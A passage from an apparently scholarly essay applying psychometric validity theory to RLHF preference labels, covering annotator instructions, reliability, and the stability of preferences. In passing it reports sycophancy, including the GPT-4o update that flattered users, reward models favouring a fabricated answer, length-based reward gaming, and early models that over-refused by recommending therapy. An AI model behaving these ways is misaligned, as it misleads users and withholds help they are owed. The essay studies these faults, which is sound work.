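- they should learn unfamiliar jobs faster than men with low scores;
- a man's score should not rise merely because he has spent another ten years in America.

The Army data support the prediction about other tests, and officers' ratings of their men give some support to the one about jobs. The table of immigrants' scores counts against the prediction about time in America. Cronbach and Meehl say that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been poor. Brigham kept the test and added to the theory the claim that immigrants were becoming less intelligent. Scientists may add such a claim, but they then need separate evidence for it.

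On this account, researchers validate an interpretation of a score rather than the test itself. Beta could be valid for finding recruits who needed an individual examination but invalid for ranking nations. One weakness of this approach is that a vague enough theory fits almost any result. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that many networks in psychology were vague and incomplete, but thought researchers should state them anyway so others could criticise them.

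### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in 1959. They observed that two scores can agree because they measure the same trait, or because they come from the same kind of test. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates all the scores.

Suppose a researcher collects a thousand chatbot replies to people who are nervous about a presentation. Annotators rate each reply for helpfulness and warmth. A week later, the recipients rate the replies for the same two qualities. The figures below are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

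| | Helpfulness, annotators | Warmth, annotators | Helpfulness, recipients | Warmth, recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, annotators | (0.90) | | | |
| Warmth, annotators | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Helpfulness, recipients | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Warmth, recipients | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske would start with the correlation of 0.35 between annotators' and recipients' ratings of helpfulness. It should be well above zero, because both groups are supposed to be rating the same quality. Such agreement is called *convergent validity*. It should also be higher than the correlations between different qualities, a requirement called *discriminant validity*. It barely exceeds the two correlations of 0.30, and it is far below the 0.75 between annotators' ratings of helpfulness and warmth.

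The annotators' "helpfulness" score therefore has more in common with their own warmth score than with what recipients found helpful. Perhaps they mistook warmth for help, or liked a reply overall and gave it high marks for everything. Their reliability of 0.90 would not have revealed the problem.

By this standard, the evidence for the Army tests is incomplete. The correlation of 0.81 between Alpha and Beta shows convergence, though both were timed group tests on paper. To also show discrimination, the psychologists would have needed to measure something else by similar methods, such as familiarity with American life, and find that it correlated less closely with the intelligence scores. The high correlation between Alpha and Beta does not rule out that both also measured such familiarity.

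### Messick's two threats

In a 1989 handbook chapter, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, sorted the ways a test can fail into two kinds. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test covers too little of its construct, and *construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when something outside the construct affects the scores.

The Army tests plausibly had both faults. Binet and Simon had described judgement as including initiative and the ability to adapt to circumstances, and a few minutes of timed puzzles can measure little of either. The question about Pierce Arrow cars was easier for men who followed the car industry, however well they reasoned. Brigham argued in defence that intelligent people generally know more and that nobody had to answer every question. This is reasonable for comparing men with similar backgrounds, but it fails when one group has had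 much less chance to learn the answers, because the irrelevant difficulty then lowers the whole group's average and does not cancel out.

Removing irrelevant influences from a test can also narrow what it measures. A test designer who removes every question that depends on culture may be left with mazes and number series, which cover less of what people mean by intelligence. A developer who asks annotators to mark only errors that anyone can verify would face the same trade-off, because the score would no longer reflect tact.

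### Borsboom's alternative

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden thought this tradition had made validity too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and makes the liquid expand. Correlation is not enough, since a tape measure measures height, not weight, even though its readings predict weight fairly well because taller people tend to be heavier.

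Cronbach and Meehl, like Messick, define validity as how well the evidence supports an interpretation, so it comes in degrees. Borsboom and colleagues define it as a fact about the world, which holds whether or not researchers have discovered it. If no single quality of helpfulness causes annotators' choices, a helpfulness score cannot be valid in Borsboom's sense, even if it predicts those choices perfectly.

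The view that correlations alone cannot establish what a test measures seems right. The definition also directs researchers to the neglected question of how people arrive at their answers. Brigham tried to address this question with his guess about the silly answers in the practical judgement test, but he never checked it. Although the definition requires the attribute to exist, its other requirements are weak. If intelligence exists and caused some of the differences in Beta scores, Beta could count as a valid measure of it even though schooling and familiarity with America caused others. A developer who adopted this definition would still need to look for Messick's irrelevant influences. In practice, researchers who want to show that an attribute causes differences in scores also have to rely on much the same evidence as other researchers.

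### Intelligence as a thick concept

These methods all assume that researchers know which construct they want to measure. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that evidence alone cannot settle that choice for intelligence, because intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do and also praises them for it.

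They argue that anyone who designs an intelligence test therefore has to judge which abilities are worth counting. Researchers also make value judgements when they check the test. Psychologists often defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, and they choose these outcomes because people value them. Even the standard of proof involves a value judgement, since a test that decides children's schooling should meet a higher standard than one nobody acts on.

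Psychologists can reply that science often turns everyday words into technical terms. Russell Warne, who led the defence of the Army tests, and Cassidy Burningham proposed that researchers study the general factor of intelligence instead. Whether results on different mental tasks correlate is a factual question, whatever anyone thinks of the people who do well on them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes an even more modest version, in which the factor is only shorthand for the correlations and need not cause anything.

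Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that intelligence researchers study not only the general factor but also narrower abilities, such as working memory, and disagree about how to divide them up. This is correct, but a researcher could still measure the general factor without any view on whether it is good to have. The technical term becomes a problem when someone uses it. A school that selects pupils by the factor has decided that it matters for schooling, and a psychologist who reports it to parents as "intelligence" is again using a word of praise. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring, who had worked on the Army data, wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. That definition leaves nothing to object to in the Army scores, but it also gives no basis for the conclusions Brigham drew from them.

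Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li still accept that once researchers have chosen what to measure and why, only considerations of truth should decide the results. Brigham's residence argument, for example, was bad whatever one's values.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li apply the same reasoning to AI benchmarks. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, averaged scores on eight tasks into one measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding, and critics complained that its designers had picked tasks largely for convenience. The designers of HELM, a broader benchmark from 2022, chose tasks for their social importance, reported several measures of performance and listed what they had left out. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend that other designers document their choices in this way, so that users can tell whether they agree with the designers about what makes a good model.

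## What "helpful" and "harmless" labels measure

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of how they collected labels for training chatbots. By that December, Anthropic had moved to the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback to train for harmlessness. Both accounts are now historical, but they are still among the fullest public descriptions of what developers ask annotators to do. The two companies took nearly opposite approaches to defining their terms.

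### Two sets of instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the definitions OpenAI wrote for the final evaluation of InstructGPT. A helpful reply follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. A truthful reply contains accurate information. A harmless reply does no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, institutions or the environment. OpenAI added, for example, that a helpful reply should not ramble or assume that "football" means American football.

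OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. A clear, thorough answer to a dangerous question could therefore win in the training data and lose in the evaluation. The two sets of labels measured different constructs, even though both recorded which reply annotators preferred.

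OpenAI also stopped asking annotators whether a reply was "potentially harmful", because answering required guessing how a customer would eventually use the text. Abusive text could hurt a chatbot user but help an engineer build an abuse filter. OpenAI instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the reply denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. These are easier to answer, though they cover only part of what people mean by harm.

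Anthropic defined much less, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they mostly let annotators interpret the two words "as they see fit". They collected the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in separate conversations. In some, annotators asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In others, known as red-teaming, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers hoped that many varied judgements would be as valuable as a smaller, more closely checked set.

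Anthropic's annotators had more guidance than this suggests. The longer instructions said that the AI should always be polite and friendly, and that annotators should never reward it for quoting a flight price it could not know. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with the regular annotators on Slack. Annotators still often preferred replies with web links that led nowhere, although the instructions warned them that the AI made up websites.

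| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank four to nine replies | Choose between two replies |
| Who wrote the prompts | OpenAI's customers, for about four-fifths of the training prompts | The annotators themselves |
| Annotators | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular workers and a larger occasional pool |
| How the developer chose them | Agreement with researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and skill with sensitive material | Quality of their writing, with no test of agreement |
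| Who answered a survey | 19 annotators: 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American; 74% under 35 | 28 regular workers: 68% white, 71% with a degree; 46% under 35 |
| Agreement | 73% between annotators | About 63% between annotators and researchers |

Two people choosing between two replies by coin flip would agree half the time, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Bai and colleagues calculated the 63% figure from about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were unusually hard. OpenAI's figure is higher, but its screening may not be the reason, because a second group of annotators, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed with each other 77% of the time.

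These figures measure reliability, not validity, and low agreement does not necessarily mean poor labelling. When Anthropic had annotators review each other's conversations, those who discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart. If the company had dismissed annotators for low agreement, it might have kept the ones who asked easy questions. OpenAI had less chance to study disagreement because most of its comparisons each had only one labeller.

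### What developers disclose now

Developers have published little about their more recent instructions to annotators. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, still gives InstructGPT's instructions as the public example. Part of the reason is that companies that supply annotators often use standard contracts that prohibit customers from releasing the data.

Unlike most AI companies, the chipmaker NVIDIA has released several sets of human judgements, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which covers a range of tasks and languages. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, and said in 2024 that it intended people working on RLHF to use it as a guide. Outsiders can read the Model Spec, but they can't see how annotators learned to apply it or how often annotators agreed. So for most commercial models, nobody outside the company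 can check what annotators meant by "helpful".

### Three roles for an annotator

Even complete instructions would leave open whose standard the annotator should apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, each with its own test of a good label.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the reply names two that produce a poisonous gas when combined. Of five annotators asked whether the reply is harmful, two say yes and three say no.

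In the role Coyne calls *extension*, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every reply. A label is valid if the designers would have given the same one, so the designers may overrule all five annotators. In this role, it makes sense to test annotators against the designers' own answers and to treat minority labels as mistakes.

When annotators serve as *evidence*, they tell the designers something the designers don't already know. If the question is whether such replies lead to poisonings, a toxicologist's label should count for more than a layperson's, and the designers can be wrong. If the question is whether the public considers such replies harmful, the annotators need no expertise but should resemble the public. The two who said yes then provide a very rough estimate that 40% of people consider them harmful, which a majority verdict would discard.

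In the role of *authority*, annotators decide what counts as harmful. Their verdict counts because of who they are, provided they are a random or representative group and the company has agreed to give them this power. As long as they use a reasonable idea of harm, no outside standard can show them to be wrong. Construct validity hardly applies to this role because a vote is not a measurement, so a critic would ask instead whether the vote was fair.

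Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, since Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. He places Anthropic's dataset under evidence. Anthropic's 63% would be a failure if the company had wanted annotators to copy its researchers. But if the annotators were supplying independent evidence, their disagreement with the researchers doesn't show which group was right.

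Both projects mixed the roles. OpenAI asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which matters only if they know something the researchers do not. Anthropic's Slack discussions probably made its annotators less independent. Coyne thinks annotators who receive no clear role will each pick their own, and that this may partly explain why they so often disagree. This is plausible but untested, and they might instead disagree because the comparisons are difficult. Researchers could test Coyne's explanation by having several groups judge the same replies, one on whether they fit company policy, another on whether most people would find them offensive, and another on whether the system should be allowed to produce them.

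Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, such as having experts judge whether a medicine dose is accurate and a representative group judge political controversies. He argues that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each combine several qualities, so no single annotator role suits every part of any of them. He accepts that somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final model, but replies that a single overall preference label already contains such a weighting, which nobody has chosen openly.

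### Length and confidence

Researchers have also studied which features of a reply win votes regardless of the instructions, and length is the simplest to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models in three settings and found that much of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF. AI judges compared the answers, so this result may partly reflect their own bias toward long ones. Lambert considers length one of the easier biases to detect and correct.

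A confident tone is harder to deal with because it can hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) had language models produce answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to mark the errors. An answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it. Overall preference scores reflected most kinds of error fairly well but underweighted factual ones. Hosking and Blunsom also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

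An example from Anthropic's tests shows how this might affect a reward model. A user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a search engine. In the other, it claims to have looked up the answer and explains the Electoral College fluently, but gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers had marked the admission of ignorance as better, but their reward models scored the false explanation much higher. Because people wrote both replies, the replies may have been unlike anything in the training data, so the example is only suggestive evidence about the annotators.

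Instructions can also push style in the opposite direction. OpenAI told its annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators had rewarded hedging and the reward model had learned to do the same. If so, the labels reflected annotators following an instruction about tone, even where that tone made the answer worse.

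### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used a language model to describe each pair of replies by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the annotators' choices with the others held constant.

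Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply annotators preferred. No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness. But a small bias in the labels can matter more after training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the score.

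The design of Anthropic's task probably contributed to sycophancy. The annotator had written the prompt, so "matching the user's beliefs" meant matching the beliefs of the person giving the label. Lambert lists as an open question whether different people should write the prompts and judge the replies, partly to avoid sycophancy. OpenAI mostly separated the two jobs, but its annotators then had to guess what a customer had wanted, so its labels were also an imperfect measure of helpfulness.

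Agreement is also sometimes correct rather than flattering, as when a model agrees with a user that Paris is the capital of France. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore re-examined Anthropic's data and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the effect size varied by dataset, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also reports that Cheng and colleagues found slightly more flattery and similar behaviour in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four datasets.

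This later evidence weakens the claim that annotators generally reward sycophancy. They seem to do so in some cases, depending on the subject, the user's claim and the method of annotation. The evidence that people reward sycophancy is stronger when users judge replies to their own messages. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier studies in which users rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models again. Participants also trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

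### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the problem. The update included several other changes, and OpenAI did not say how much the ratings contributed.

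Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the model based on the other results.

Campbell and Fiske's distinction between a trait and the method of measuring it explains why the user trial gave so little protection. The ratings had rewarded approval and the trial measured it too, so their agreement may have come from the shared method. The experts used a different method and got a different answer. OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them and would treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release.

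### Is style an error?

Someone could object that much of this research treats ordinary tastes as mistakes. People like friendly, well-organised answers, and a chatbot that provides them is doing its job. The nervous speaker who wants comfort is not making a mistake by choosing the warmer reply.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this objection. The researchers collected 317 million real judgements (including votes on stories, prizes for papers and decisions to accept computer code) and compared how well three kinds of model predicted them. One used only checks that a program could run, another added written criteria for an AI judge, and the third learned directly from the texts and judgements. The checks and written criteria together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields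 such as law and journalism, but as little as 61% in the fields where taste was hardest to put into words, including creative writing and peer review.

The rest could have been accidental, so Spangher and colleagues tried to remove features that predicted success without making a text better, such as the time of day it was posted. A gap remained in every field. People therefore seem to share preferences that they cannot fully explain, and a developer who used only a written list of criteria would lose some of them. The judgements concern stories, articles and code more than chatbot replies, for which the gap may be larger or smaller.

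Whether the influence of style on a rating counts as error depends on what the label is meant to measure. A rater's liking for warmth is part of what a "preferred" label measures, but for a "truthful" label it is one of Messick's irrelevant influences. "Helpful" is harder to judge, because tone can help a frightened person but merely please someone who wants a recipe.

One reasonable test is whether people would still want the feature if they knew how it affected their judgment. Someone who likes a friendly tone will probably still like it after learning that the developer chose it, but someone who overlooked a factual error because the answer sounded confident would probably want to change their vote. Much of tone and layout passes this test, while the effect that Hosking and Blunsom found and agreement with false beliefs both fail it.

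Coyne would leave most questions of style to the designers, since there is no factually or morally right answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. That seems right for a choice between two harmless tones, but it is less convincing for flattery, which can change what users believe and do.

### Convergent and discriminant checks

Anthropic's paper partly carries out both checks that Campbell and Fiske required. For convergence, Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written earlier to illustrate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models picked the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. They also gave lower scores to chatbot replies that people outside the project had labelled harmful. Both results suggest that the labels contain real information about helpfulness and harmlessness.

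It is harder to tell whether the two labels measure different qualities. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Bai and colleagues conclude that the two qualities conflict. But both labels might reflect a single quality, willingness to comply, which annotators rewarded in ordinary conversations and marked as harmful in red-teaming. When someone asks for help robbing a bank, a model can look harmless just by refusing. Some early models trained on these labels were overcautious and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

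Larger reward models trained on both sets of labels did well on both. They may have learned two separate qualities or, as Bai and colleagues suggest, learned to recognise the type of conversation and score it accordingly. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, because annotators judged helpfulness in one kind of conversation and harmlessness in another.

For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers classified 6,501 preferences from the same dataset by the human values they contained. On a trial set of 200, their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. This shows that trained readers can reliably identify values in the text, but the original annotator may have chosen a reply for some other reason, such as its length.

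*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) carries the full procedure further for a different instrument, a personality questionnaire for language models. The paper checks convergent and discriminant validity and compares the models' answers with human ratings of their behaviour. The researchers relied mainly on human ratings because AI judges might share the biases of the models they were judging.

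No comparable study accompanies InstructGPT or Anthropic's dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the validity of preferences as a foundational gap in RLHF, and their checks test whether an annotator has a preference at all. To find out what a "helpful" label measures, a developer could have annotators and subject experts rate the same ordinary and red-teaming replies for helpfulness and harm, then use the ratings to fill in Campbell and Fiske's matrix.

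## Non-attitudes and preferences formed during the question

Campbell and Fiske's matrix can show what a "helpful" label measures only if the annotators had a view to report. Political scientists and psychologists have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions without having a view. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

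A single answer looks the same in both cases, and also if the annotator has a weak preference, will later change her mind or isn't paying attention. Suppose an annotator compares the two replies to the nervous speaker several times over a month.

| Behind the answer | The annotator | Likely pattern over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no view on how to calm a stranger, and picks a reply to finish the task | Close to chance, unless a habit decides it |
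| Constructed preference | Picks the warm reply because the previous task was about grief | Changes when the surroundings change |
| Weak preference | Slightly favours the warm reply | Usually the same |
| Changed mind | Comes to favour bluntness after giving a talk herself | Steady, then steady the other way |
| Inattention | Has a view but skipped the second reply | Mistakes even when one reply is plainly bad |

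A developer would want to discard the non-attitude, keep the weak preference and use the later answer of the person who changed her mind. But all three can produce the same pattern of answers, and two answers are rarely enough to tell them apart.

### Converse's panel

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The interviewers had even told people that they didn't need to have an opinion.

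Answers given four years apart agreed about as well as answers given two years apart. They would have agreed less if people had gradually changed their minds. Converse inferred that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered as if they were flipping a coin. This model fitted the question about power and housing almost perfectly, and the other questions less well. For power and housing, it implied that less than a fifth of the sample had a real opinion.

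In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen blamed the questions instead. Someone who wants public power stations and private housing has a clear view, but no good way to express it in one answer. The two explanations are hard to separate because both can produce the same level of agreement. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip coins, 65% will take the same side twice, which is Converse's 13 in 20. If everyone has a fixed opinion but a vague question leads each person to give the wrong answer about 23% of the time, 65% will again take the same side twice. Agreement doesn't fall as the interval grows in either case.

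Achen found that well-informed people answered almost as erratically as everyone else, which suggests that the questions were at fault. Later researchers found further support for this when they averaged several questions on one subject and got much steadier results. But others found that people who follow politics do answer more consistently, which suggests that some erratic answers come from people who have no opinion. Both explanations are probably partly right. They call for different remedies, because a better question only helps people who have an opinion.

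### Opinions on invented laws

In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the act, the share who gave one fell by more than half.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with real but obscure bills, such as the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. They doubted that the answers were random. People seemed to guess what a bill would do from its name, then respond sensibly to the bill they imagined. Such an answer reveals something about the person but doesn't measure support for the actual bill.

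### Answers as samples of considerations

John Zaller developed this idea in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which he called "essentially a synthesis and extension" of Converse's early work, according to Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015). Zaller thought most people have no single opinion on an issue but many considerations, or reasons to lean one way or the other, and that they answer from the few that come to mind.

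Suppose 70% of an annotator's considerations favour the warm reply. If she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she will make the same choice on two occasions 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If she thinks of five and follows the majority, this rises to about 73%. Although her answers are unstable, she does lean towards warmth, and a developer could estimate how much by asking her repeatedly. On this account, stable answers can also mislead, because a task that always brings the same considerations to mind will get steady answers that don't reflect the others.

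### Preference reversals

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people's preferences can depend on how they express them. For example, many people choose a 90% chance of winning $10 over a 10% chance of winning $90, but put a higher price on the second bet. The usual explanation is that people focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. Slovic and others concluded that people construct preferences to suit the task.

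O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, asked how much of this pattern random error could explain. Suppose 80% of people prefer the safer bet and everyone chooses the bet they prefer, but pricing is so difficult that a quarter of the people in each group put the higher price on the bet they like less. Then 80% will choose the safer bet and only 65% will price it higher, although nobody's preference has changed.

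The economists compared the results of 323 earlier experiments with what stable but noisy preferences could produce. Even under their strictest assumptions, they could statistically reject stable preferences in only about 20% of the experiments. This is weak evidence of stability, because stable but noisy preferences are compatible with so many results. When they used data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest, contrary to the traditional claim that people are more cautious when choosing.

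Noise therefore explains much of the classic evidence, but probably not all of it. The later test also assumes that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, and if they don't, that could produce the same rejections.

### The search for non-attitudes in preference data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two datasets. The final version of their paper, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, is a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, so they use the data mainly to support an argument.

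For the PRISM dataset, about 1,500 people from many countries talked with chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on their scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these datasets because the same annotator had rated similar items in each, which is rare in the most widely used preference datasets. Their method had three steps:

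1. They used a language model to score the similarity of prompts, then kept pairs that the same annotator had rated and that reached 0.90 in PRISM or 0.70 in PluriHarms.
2. They called a pair inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.
3. They classified some of the inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (such as a misread task) or genuine but unsettled preferences.

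By this standard, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. One PRISM annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The PRISM rate is uncertain because a robustness check in the same paper gives 54.9% at the same similarity threshold. The lower rate is also hard to reconcile with the average difference of 23.7 points across all the pairs. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the others would have to differ by nearly 60 on average.

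A more serious problem is that many of the inconsistent pairs compare different replies. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. An annotator who scores one reply 90 and a different reply to the same prompt 50 may prefer the first, and the dataset is meant to record such preferences.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. All 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of these differed in meaning. In one pair, for example, the first prompt is about what gains the trust of children under 12 online, and the second is about 14- to 16-year-olds. An annotator could reasonably score the two differently.

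The three remaining pairs of equivalent prompts provide better evidence. Annotators' scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. The share of these larger differences ranged from 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but it is hard to see how any difference between the reactor requests could justify that gap.

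### The 44 identical repeats

To test PRISM more strictly, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because every case was selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also based the classification partly on the text's content, and usually called an inconsistency a non-attitude if no one could plausibly have a preference about such content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes. The researchers took this pattern as support for their categories, but their coding rule made it very likely.

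PRISM participants could also have had a reason to score a greeting differently. They often scored several replies side by side, so "Hi there!" might deserve a higher score next to a rambling reply than next to a charming one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe what the annotators were thinking, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

### Milder ratings and flipped verdicts

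Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and that the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistent answers lean in one direction, averaging will not cancel them out.

However, "inconsistency" here is how much an annotator's ratings varied across different prompts within a harm theme, such as privacy, divided by the variation in random sets of that annotator's ratings. It does not measure whether annotators changed their answers. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who carefully separates them within a theme will look inconsistent, while one who rates everything in the theme close to 100 will look consistent and severe. This could produce at least part of the correlation.

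The claim that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of verdicts also needs correcting. According to the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with draws from all the annotators, 17 of the 150 verdicts (about 11%) flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure seems to add the two results together, but only the first measures the effect of removing inconsistent annotators.

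Even 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would flip if the researchers removed half the annotators at random. That figure would probably be lower in ordinary data, because nearly two-thirds of the PluriHarms prompts came from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

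### Asking the same person again

The strongest evidence comes from studies that ask people the same question more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People almost never changed their answers on cases where nearly everyone agreed, but on controversial cases they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time.

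In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers varied 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Some people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. Perhaps they were tired, or perhaps their views had become clearer, but the researchers could not tell which from the choices alone.

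They also trained models on each person's answers. For one common type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. Some of this gap was inevitable, since the models had to predict answers from the same unstable people, and no model can predict the random variation in those answers.

These were moral choices about patients. The closest test on chatbot replies is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like replies that draw on personal information about them. Ten participants compared the same replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, close to Converse's 13 in 20. The figure was 74% where they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With such a small sample, this difference could be due to chance. But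 if it holds up, developers who discard the degree of preference lose a useful guide to which answers people would repeat.

Some judgements are much steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two replies on a five-point scale. When they later saw some pairs again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality, so a developer can't assume that annotators who are reliable on one task will be reliable on another.

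### Does random variation average out?

The main defence of current practice is that unstable answers don't matter when many are combined. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made a similar case for opinion polls in *The Rational Public* (1992), arguing that public opinion as a whole can be stable and sensible even when individuals' answers are not.

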